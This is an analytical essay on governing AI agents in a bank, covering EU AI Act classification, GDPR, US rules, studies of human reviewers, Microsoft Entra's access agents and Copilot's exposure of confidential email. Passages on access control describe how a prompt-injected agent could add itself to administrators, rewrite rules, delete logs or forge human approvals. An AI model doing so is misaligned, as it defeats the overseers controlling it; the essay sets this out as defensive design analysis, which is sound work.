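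The strict limit could also deprive organisations of real benefits. In November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners that covers agents in lending, payments and fraud detection. The OCC says AI can help banks serve customers faster, detect more financial crime, lower costs and expand access to financial services. Much of this work is sensitive and more than low-risk. The OCC therefore suggests that banks strengthen controls as the potential consequences grow. It notes that a simple program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework sets no new supervisory expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*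 (2026).

Refusing to use an agent also has risks. Clerks make mistakes and fall for fraud, and the agencies do not compare clerks' error rates with those of agents. If an agent caught many more fraudulent invoices than the clerks did, keeping it away from payments could increase the bank's losses.

The agencies accept that agents have benefits, and the Australian Signals Directorate calls them a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders. The agencies advise organisations to pursue these benefits gradually and put containment first until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. This is reasonable for payments, where one compromised agent could repeat a fraud many times before anyone noticed. It is less convincing for an agent that only flags suspicious invoices for a clerk, because the bank can get much of the benefit without giving the agent any power to pay. The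 agencies also don't explain how to tell when standards are mature enough to relax containment.

### NIST's unfinished standards for agents

NIST is working on a set of standards that could help. It plans to adapt its general catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), to AI through a series of "overlays", each of which would select and adjust controls for a particular use. A concept paper in August 2025 proposed five overlays, for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers.

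Progress has been slow. In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, an early version for discussion that comes before a first public draft. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed both agent overlays as proposals when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026, and had no draft of either. The update also renamed the project, because an executive order in September had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

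Australia has moved faster, with September controls that turn much of the joint guidance into numbered recommendations an auditor could check one by one, such as giving every agent its own identity and logging every tool call centrally. An organisation outside Australia could use these controls while it waits for NIST, but they don't specify which tasks are too risky to give an agent.

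## The EU AI Act and decisions about jobs, credit and benefits

Unlike the Australian controls, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists the uses that count as high-risk. Many of them are decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare benefit. The Act permits these uses on certain conditions, and one of the main ones is that people oversee the system. The overseers may simply accept the model's output, and an experiment on hiring suggests that they often do.

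The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. If the bank buys a system for screening job applications, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but if the bank builds its own system, it is both.

### How the Act decides what is high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6*, the official online text of the classification rule, sets out two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. It can be in a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices, or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III includes university admissions, so a system like Stanford's admissions screener would be high-risk by default.

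Annex III covers recruitment systems that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. It also covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. Banks already follow strict rules on many of their models, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes combining the Act with those rules as a key challenge for the sector. For benefits, Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential help, or to cut, stop or reclaim it.

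The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification depends on the purpose the provider states. The same model is high-risk if it is sold for scoring loan applicants but not if it is sold for summarising meetings. Annex III also leaves out much of what worries the cyber security agencies. The bank's coding agent, for example, would probably fall outside it, because the Act is mainly about people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

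A listed system can escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. This exemption applies to four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task, such as copying dates and degrees from a CV into a form
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's letter
- detecting departures from past decisions, such as a recruiter who has suddenly become stricter, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless someone reviews it properly
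- preparing for an assessment, such as translating foreign CVs

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Otherwise, a vendor could claim the last exception for any score by describing it as preparation for the recruiter's own assessment. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work or their economic situation. CV screeners that score applicants do this, and so do credit scoring systems. The form-filling tool probably does not, because it copies facts without evaluating anyone.

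Splitting the screener into parts would not help the vendor much. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines leave a component outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable, does purely procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The same applies to systems made up of several agents.

A system can still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, writes that an employment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a human's decision. Mondaq's *The EU's new high risk AI rulebook* says regulators are also likely to look at how a tool is used in practice, such as whether managers systematically rely on the model's rankings.

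The Act required the Commission to publish these guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

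Vendors decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, much as Stanford's staff classify their own systems. A vendor that claims an exemption must document its reasons and enter the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the document. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the database entry, so vendors no longer have to include a summary of their reasons. A rejected applicant can therefore find out that a vendor claims an exemption, but has to rely on an authority to check whether the claim is sound.

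### A CV screener under the Act

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 job applications a year and buys a screener that scores each one from 0 to 100. Recruiters start with the highest scores and stop when they have enough people to interview. The screener is high-risk because it filters job applications, and no exemption is available because it profiles applicants.

The vendor must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and accuracy. Under Article 14, it must also design the screener so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its scores, disregard or reverse them, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A recruiter who sees a score of 31, for example, should probably be able to open the full application, see roughly what lowered the score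 and move the applicant up the list.

Article 26 requires the bank itself to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must monitor the screener, suspend it if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Before using the screener to rank employees for promotion, it must inform them and their representatives.

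Before using its credit model, the bank must also assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights. Public authorities must do the same for most high-risk uses, including benefits decisions, but private employers do not have to do this for a CV screener. This difference is hard to justify, because missing out on a job often harms a person more than being refused a credit card.

The bank could also take on the vendor's duties without meaning to. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into the bank's general-purpose chatbot and asks for the ten best. The vendor didn't sell the chatbot for recruitment, so it had no reason to classify it as high-risk. If the bank adopts this way of screening applicants, it changes the chatbot's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

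The European Union spelled out in the Omnibus how the original vendor must help in such cases, including by providing technical documentation and describing known limitations. But the vendor doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Chatbot vendors have good reason to include that restriction in their terms, and the bank would then have to document a model it knows little about. The bank would do better to forbid this use and buy a screening tool built for the purpose.

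### When the duties begin

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that vendors can follow to show they comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

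Many older systems will be exempt for longer. A system on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy of a screener in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies to new customers in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which gives benefit claimants a protection that job applicants lack.

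Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design. This may be difficult for a screener built on an LLM, because AI companies regularly withdraw old models. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. Replacing it should count, because a new model could score the same applicants quite differently.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only bought time. The second point is fair with respect to human oversight, since the Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. It did relax a general duty to train staff who work with any kind of AI. Organisations must now support their staff in developing AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

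### When a person's involvement counts in law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the bank. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

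The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer. If a loan officer genuinely makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply and gives the applicant no right to contest it. A careless reviewer could therefore leave applicants worse off than having no reviewer, because the reviewer would catch few mistakes but give the bank an argument against their right to contest.

European data protection authorities have long held that a token reviewer does not count as human involvement in a decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in a case against Uber, which had blocked several drivers from its app over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

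The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

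The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would make the decision but be unable to explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain the score but would not be responsible for the decision.

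The same reasoning seems to apply to a vendor that scores job applicants for the bank. It applies less clearly when the bank calculates the scores itself, because one organisation is then responsible for both the score and the decision. The court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score. On its own, frequent agreement between reviewers and a model is weak evidence of such reliance, because careful reviewers would also usually agree with an accurate model. How often reviewers overrule the model when it is wrong would be more informative.

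### The US federal rules

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. It defines the "high-impact" label that some agencies removed from their systems around the April 2026 deadline. The label applies if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The minimum safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

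Unlike the AI Act, the memorandum does not bind private companies. It also allows waivers, which the Act does not give deployers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers, report them to OMB and publish a summary.

An agency short of caseworkers might be tempted to seek a waiver by calling human review an unacceptable impediment. A waiver is still better than removing the system's high-impact label, because it leaves a record of both the label and the missing safeguard.

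The three sets of rules treat a human reviewer differently:

| Rule | When it applies | What adding a reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III | The provider intends the system for a listed use, and no exemption fits | Nothing, if the system profiles people |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision rests solely on automated processing | Article 22 stops applying, if the review is genuine |
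| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision | The agency may conclude that the AI is no longer a principal basis |

### Do reviewers correct the model?

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to biased hiring recommendations. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States who screened CVs for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner.

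In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to catch inattentive participants. Anyone who did not choose him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

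Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other three, a simulated AI gave neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, in random order. The moderate bias was about as large as the researchers had measured in three real language models. The severely biased AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other.

For well-paid jobs, participants favoured white candidates 49% of the time, both without AI recommendations and with neutral ones. The figure rose to 75% when the AI moderately favoured white candidates and to 90% when it severely favoured them. When the AI favoured the other group, the figure fell to 25% with moderate bias and 9% with severe bias. Participants removed almost none of the moderate bias and only a little of the severe bias. The results for low-paid jobs were similar overall, though some differences were not statistically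 significant.

Hiring experience made no clear difference. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor could still be influenced by them. When the recommendations were severely biased against white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour those candidates than when they saw no recommendations.

The experiment probably exaggerates how easily a model would sway a professional recruiter. Because the four main candidates were equally good, following the AI was a harmless way to break a tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment did not test whether people would accept an obvious mistake. The participants were paid volunteers from an online platform, and in 15% of rounds they chose the unqualified candidate. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds and others affected by an error in the recommendations, and analysed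 the remaining 1,526. They call for further studies of experienced recruiters and of systems that give scores.

But many real hiring decisions are also close. A recruiter comparing a few good CVs cannot tell that the model has favoured white men in most of its recent recommendations. That pattern is visible only in the totals, so someone at the bank has to check them. The EU's Omnibus made this easier by letting deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data would not work, and they must delete the data afterwards. The provision does not require them to look for bias.

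Training might help, but the evidence is limited. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. They then made less stereotypical choices, with shifts of about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. This suggests that the bank should show recruiters the screener's actual record, including which groups it has underrated.

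### Can human oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the promise of oversight legitimises flawed systems. Suppose critics object that a model for detecting benefit fraud is unreliable. The agency replies that a caseworker will check every result, and goes ahead with the model. When the model wrongly flags someone, the agency can blame the caseworker, who may have had a few minutes and no way to tell that the model was wrong.

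Something like this happened in Poland, where job centres began using a program in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas reported for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Their reasons included a lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors.

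Another study suggests that reviewers can do better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined staff who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child welfare hotline in the United States. A technical fault made some scores wrong for a time, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overruling it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They could also draw on the call itself and the family's records. The participants in the hiring experiment had no comparable information, because the CVs gave them no reason to prefer one group.

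This suggests that trained reviewers can add protection if they have independent information, enough time to use it and the authority to overrule the model. Wilson and colleagues also want to keep people in hiring decisions, because people are flexible, can exercise moral judgement and can be held accountable. But Green's point about legitimacy still applies when an organisation assumes, without checking, that its reviewers meet these conditions. He proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then to submit the plan to public review.

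The first of these requirements would suit private companies too. If human review is a compensating control for a model that nobody can prove fair, the bank should know roughly how well that review works. Article 26 requires competent reviewers but does not require the bank to measure how many mistakes they catch. The bank could measure this by occasionally giving a strong test application a low score and checking whether a recruiter notices. If recruiters miss nine out of ten of these errors, the bank should not rely on their review to justify using the screener.

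### Time, staff and appeals

Careful review is expensive. Reading the bank's 10,000 applications would take 133 hours at the experiment's pace of about 48 seconds per CV. At five minutes each, it would take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work for one person. Wilson and colleagues mention a company that reported saving over £1 million and cutting its hiring time by 90% with AI screening. Reading every application carefully would use up much of a saving like that.

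The bank will therefore want to review only some of the applications. To find unfair rejections, it could have recruiters read a random sample of low-scoring applications without seeing the scores, since they will otherwise naturally read the high-scoring ones. If 15 out of a sample of 300 deserved an interview, the screener would probably be wrongly rejecting about 5% of the low-scoring group, or some 450 people if the group numbered 9,000. At five minutes per application, the sample would take 25 hours to read.

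A slow review of welfare benefits can do as much harm as a wrong decision. An agency could let the model approve straightforward claims but require human approval for every refusal, and keep paying existing claimants while someone reviews a proposed cut. Some people would receive money they were not entitled to, and the agency might never recover it, but that is usually less harmful than leaving someone without rent money because of a model's mistake.

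Appeals can catch errors that a reviewer would miss, because the person affected often knows facts that the organisation does not. A loan applicant can point out that a debt on their file belongs to someone with the same name, but only if they know the decision was based on that debt. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in many high-risk decisions, including those that a human makes. It does not give them a right to a new decision.

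Appeals are less useful against bias, because a rejected job applicant cannot see how the screener scored everyone else. They may also come too late, after the bank has filled the job. The bank could offer an applicant who wins an appeal an interview for the next suitable vacancy. It could also rescore other applicants the same error might have affected, since most of them will not have appealed.

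## Microsoft Entra and AI that recommends system access

The bank's IT department uses its model for access decisions in the other sense, about who may use a computer system. Microsoft sells AI agents for related work in Entra, its service for managing accounts and sign-ins. Of the two most relevant agents, one proposes rules for signing in. The other, which Microsoft withdrew in spring 2026, advised reviewers on whether people should keep their existing access. Neither agent decides individual requests.

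### What the Conditional Access agent can change

Microsoft calls Entra's sign-in rules Conditional Access policies. A policy might require multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) or block devices that don't meet the company's security requirements. Gaps appear over time, for instance when a new employee isn't in any of the groups that a policy covers.

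Microsoft says its Conditional Access Optimization Agent normally runs every 24 hours and checks whether an organisation's access policies cover the users, applications and AI agents added in the past day. It can then suggest adding people to a policy, merging two similar policies or creating a new one, with reasons for each suggestion. A single run covers at most 300 users and 150 applications, so a bank that added 1,000 accounts in one day after a merger could not assume that the agent had checked them all.

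An administrator must approve any change to an existing policy. New policies start in report-only mode, so they don't yet affect anyone's sign-in, and under Microsoft's newer default settings an administrator must allow the agent to create even these. The agent has its own identity, whose permissions reinforce the approval rule. The permissions Microsoft listed for it in January 2026 let it read various data but create only report-only policies. With those permissions, a manipulated agent could draft a bad policy but not enforce it.

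Other parts of the set-up are less cautious. Microsoft advises against setting up the agent from an account whose powers must be activated for each use, because the agent may then fail to log in. The six agencies, by contrast, advise issuing powerful credentials only when needed. Administrators also can't stop a run once it has started, although Stanford would require a kill switch for a high-tier system. The lack of one matters less while the agent can only make proposals.

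Microsoft has made the Conditional Access Optimization Agent generally available. *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026) records a change to the agent's documentation as late as 30 June. The agent's link to the ticketing system ServiceNow, its file uploads and its activity-based runs are still previews. Before April 2026, Microsoft also listed two other Entra agents as previews, one for managing applications and one for investigating risky accounts.

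### The withdrawn Access Review Agent

In an access review, a manager or another reviewer periodically checks whether people still need their access. Microsoft's Access Review Agent collected seven signals for each person, including whether they had signed in recently, had left the company, or had much in common with others who had the same access. A fixed scoring method turned the signals into a recommendation to approve or deny access. An LLM then wrote a justification and answered the reviewer's questions in a chat, and the reviewer made the final decision under their own identity.

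The LLM therefore explained the recommendation but did not make it. This protects against some model errors, but a fluent explanation might make reviewers less likely to question a poor score. Microsoft limited the possible damage by excluding administrator roles in Entra and in its cloud service, Azure. It also capped each review at 35 decisions, so the agent was of little use to a large department.

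Microsoft decided not to turn the preview into a finished product, citing unspecified customer feedback, and scheduled its removal for 27 March 2026. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) shows that Microsoft deleted the agent's pages on 1 April. The company says it will use what it learned to improve its ordinary access reviews.

### Trying out a policy before enforcing it

Suppose the bank wants to let people into the payments system only from company laptops. Microsoft explains that in report-only mode, Entra evaluates the policy at each sign-in and logs the result but doesn't enforce the policy. The log might show that the policy would block 40 contractors who use their own laptops. The bank could then give them company laptops before turning the policy on.

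Report-only mode reveals wrongful refusals better than wrongful grants. An intruder who satisfies the new policy looks like any other successful user in the log, and one whom the policy would stop can still get in while the bank keeps it in report-only mode. A week's log also misses accountants who sign in only at the end of the quarter. And because Entra doesn't prompt users for multifactor authentication in this mode, the log shows who would have been prompted but not whether they could have completed it.

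The next step is a phased rollout. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes five phases, from small, low-risk groups to larger, riskier ones. The agent proposes the groups, and an administrator edits the plan and starts it. If the policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins in any phase, Entra pauses the rollout and returns the policy to report-only mode. Microsoft introduced phased rollout as a preview, but its newer list of preview features doesn't include it, so it is probably now a finished feature.

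The 10% limit is a crude measure of harm. If a phase includes 2,000 sign-ins and the policy blocks all 50 from the team that runs overnight payments, only 2.5% of sign-ins fail and the rollout continues. A policy meant to block outdated software could exceed the limit by working as intended. The bank should also check its most important teams individually.

### Separating the recommendation from the decision

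The bank could use a similar separation for individual access requests. Suppose a trainee writes that they need last month's invoices to answer a supplier's question. The model turns this into the narrowest permission that would do, such as read-only access to invoices for a week. Ordinary software then applies fixed rules to check that the trainee's job allows the permission and that granting it would not let anyone both create and approve a payment. If the request passes, the software grants the access and sets an expiry date. If the trainee needs an exceptional right, such as administrator access, the person responsible for the payments system must approve it.

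A small test suggests that the fixed rules help. *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model judged requests for data against written policies. Adding fixed rules and refusal by default raised correct decisions from 10 out of 14 to 13 out of 14, and the system no longer approved any request that it had to refuse. Fourteen cases are far too few to estimate an error rate.

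A model may not be able to tell which requests need a person's review. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) proposes automatic approval only when the risk and the model's uncertainty are both below fixed thresholds. But confidence is not a dependable signal in every model. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) compared models' decisions about smartphone app permissions with those of 307 people. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more people agreed with its decision, but GPT-4.1's confidence was not significantly related to agreement. The bank would do better to send all requests for exceptional rights to a person, however confident the model is.

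The model must also be unable to extend its own permissions, because every other limit depends on this one. If it can add accounts to groups, a prompt injection hidden in a request could get it to add its own account to the administrators' group. It could then rewrite the rules and delete the logs. It could also extend its permissions indirectly, such as by appointing a more lenient approver. Microsoft's tool is an AI agent that checks policies for AI agents, so a bank using it should have a person examine any proposal that affects the tool's own account.

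*Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes the stricter rule that an agent acting for someone must always have fewer permissions than that person. Software checks this when the organisation registers the agent, and rejects any agent that breaks the rule.

### An approval channel the agent cannot alter

If a person's approval arrives through a channel that the agent can write to, a compromised agent could forge it. If the agent can read the one-time code that the approver uses to confirm, it could enter the code itself. Mouzouni therefore sets three conditions for approving high-stakes actions: the channel is outside the environment where the agent runs, the agent can neither read it nor write to it, and the approver proves their identity separately, for example with an app on their own phone.

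Mouzouni surveyed four platforms for building agents: Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, AWS Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. All four had ways to involve a person, but none met all three conditions. Copilot Studio partly met the first because it can ask for approval by email, but the reply goes back into data the agent can read. AWS can enforce fixed rules outside the agent's code, which Mouzouni considers an important partial advance. However, those rules only allow or block an action and don't send it to a person.

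The survey is weaker evidence than a security test because Mouzouni worked alone, relied on the vendors' published documents and compared the platforms with his own design. He acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen the findings. The products may also have changed since early 2026, and the survey did not cover Entra's agents. Failing the conditions doesn't prove that an agent could forge an approval. An agent that can read the word "approved" after the decision is much less worrying than one that can read the approver's code.

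When Entra is linked to ServiceNow, the agent opens a ticket for each suggestion and monitors it. Staff approve or reject the suggestion in ServiceNow, and the agent can make the change once someone approves it. A bank using this feature should make sure that the agent's ServiceNow account cannot approve tickets or edit them after approval.

Even a secure channel doesn't help if the approver misunderstands the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe agent requests when they saw a conventional prompt, but only 29 of 120 when the prompt set out the consequences. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since a plain chronological log with the same facts led to 39 unsafe approvals, and the difference between 39 and 29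 could be due to chance. The bank should have separate software gather those facts, because a compromised agent could leave out the important ones.

### How often these systems make mistakes

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) describes Microsoft's test of how much its agent helps administrators. In the test, 162 freelance administrators did four tasks in a simulated organisation, and about half of them could see the agent's suggestions. Those with the agent scored 48% higher and took 43% less time to reach the same accuracy. When the task was to add new users to the right policy, 76% succeeded with the agent and 49% without it.

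That is a substantial benefit, but about a quarter of the administrators who had the agent still failed, even though they needed to find only half of the right users. The trial did not measure how often the agent's suggestions were wrong or whether people relied on them too much.

Groschupp and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately, though for phone apps and with models that newer ones now outperform. They gave GPT-4o a short statement of each user's preferences. In 10.4% of all decisions, it granted access that the user had refused, and in 19.2% it refused access that the user had granted. Some of these disagreements were the user's mistake. When users reconsidered a sample of them, they sided with the model 49% of the time. The study also assumed that no app would try to trick the model, which a bank cannot assume.

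*LLMAC* (2026) reports that its model made access decisions with 98.5% accuracy on the paper's own test data, which included rules about submitting and grading homework. A bank could not use this figure to estimate how often its own model would wrongly grant access to a payments system.

### A thousand access requests

Accuracy can be a poor guide to which system is better. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 access requests, 950 legitimate and 50 improper, and can set its model to be lenient or strict. The lenient setting lets through 10% of improper requests (its false negative rate) and refuses 2% of legitimate ones (its false positive rate). The strict setting lets through 2% of improper requests and refuses 10% of legitimate ones.

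Suppose also that 1 in 100 wrongful grants leads to a loss of £500,000, so a wrongful grant costs £5,000 on average. A wrongful refusal costs £80 in staff time.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful grants | 5 | 1 |
| Wrongful refusals | 19 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 90.4% |
| Cost of wrongful grants | £25,000 | £5,000 |
| Cost of wrongful refusals | £1,520 | £7,600 |
| Total cost | £26,520 | £12,600 |

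The strict setting makes four times as many mistakes but costs less than half as much. A model that granted every request would be 95% accurate, better than the strict setting, but it would grant all 50 improper requests.

The strict setting prevents four wrongful grants but causes 76 more wrongful refusals. It is therefore better only if a wrongful grant does more than 19 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That is likely for payments but not for a room-booking system, so the bank should choose the setting separately for each system.

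Human approval could reduce the lenient setting's losses. If all five wrongful grants involved exceptional rights, approvers who did as well as the experiment's participants would stop about two with a conventional prompt and about four with the better prompt.

But a single refusal could cost the bank more than it saved by being strict. Suppose one of the 76 extra refusals keeps an engineer from fixing an outage for two hours, and the outage costs £20,000 an hour. The £40,000 loss is almost three times the saving.

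### Emergency access

Under refusal by default, a request fails unless a rule or a person allows it. An attacker therefore can't gain access by crashing the approval service or by making a request that the rules don't cover. But if the service crashes during an outage, engineers can't get in either. A faulty policy could also lock out the administrators who need to correct it.

Organisations therefore keep "break-glass" accounts, which are exempt from some of the normal policies and meant only for emergencies. Microsoft's agent looks for policies with no exceptions, because they could cause a lockout. Administrators can also give the agent written instructions, and one of Microsoft's examples tells it to exclude a "Break Glass" group from any policy that requires multifactor authentication. However, a model might not follow an instruction in its prompt, so the bank should have ordinary software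 check that each policy contains the exemption.

An exempt account is also an attractive target, so it needs other protection. The bank could split the password between two safes, alert the security team whenever anyone uses the account, and change the password afterwards. The account must work when the model, the ticketing system and the usual sign-in method are all down, and the agent must have no way to use or change it. The bank should also test the account regularly to find problems, such as half the password being out of date, before an outage.

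Most urgent requests don't need such a powerful account. If the payments system needs repair at 2 a.m., a fixed rule could give any engineer on that night's rota one hour of repair access, alert the security team at once and require a review the next morning. The engineer must not be able to edit the rota.

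## Microsoft 365 Copilot and confidential email

Entra controls which systems the bank's employees can open. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, works with the access they already have. It summarises a company's files and emails and answers questions about them. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) puts the number of paid licences at over 30 million. In early 2026, a fault let Copilot summarise confidential emails even though companies had set up rules to prevent this.

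### How Copilot finds a document

Suppose an analyst at the bank asks Copilot who praised a supplier's design work. Copilot searches the bank's emails and files by keyword and through a semantic index. Microsoft explains that the index stores text as vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. The search can find an email that calls the design "amazing" without using the word "praise". Copilot adds the relevant material to the analyst's question and sends both to an LLM. It then processes the model's reply, using the index again, and shows the analyst the result.

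The search runs with the analyst's own permissions, so it should return only material that the analyst could already open. The analyst gains no extra permissions by using Copilot, which avoids the simplest form of the confused deputy problem. But Copilot can draw on everything the analyst can open, however narrow the question.

### Why easy search makes old permissions dangerous

Many employees can open far more files than they need. Microsoft blames this mostly on configuration mistakes, such as a SharePoint site (a shared online file store) that is open to the whole company, or a folder whose permissions differ from those of its site. Redmond describes permissions at Copilot's launch as an "unmanaged jungle" in which much of the security came from files being hard to find.

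Copilot can expose files that were protected only by being hard to find. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of sensitive HR documents on a site shared with every employee. Nobody may have noticed them while people had to browse to the site, but an employee who asks Copilot about pay could get an answer drawn from them. Copilot doesn't change the permissions, but it makes it much more likely that someone will take advantage of one that is too broad. An attacker who takes over an employee's account can use Copilot to search just as quickly as the employee could.

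The proper remedy is least privilege. For example, administrators can restrict a SharePoint site to one group, which shuts out everyone else, including people with old permissions or links. But a large company needs a long time to review years of permissions, and it will miss some. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) describes an analyst at a bank who can read confidential board papers because someone gave a project group access three years ago. Until the bank finds that mistake, it needs another way to keep the papers out of Copilot's answers.

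### Labels and data loss prevention rules

A sensitivity label marks a file or email as, for example, Confidential. It can also encrypt the content and limit what each reader can do with it. If a user is allowed to view a document but not copy its text, Copilot won't summarise the document for them, though it can still give them a link.

A label without encryption does not keep Copilot out by itself. The company also needs a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, which restricts what people or software can do with sensitive data. The bank could write one that stops Copilot from processing anything labelled Confidential. Microsoft introduced these rules for Copilot in November 2024. It extended them to emails, starting with a preview in June 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

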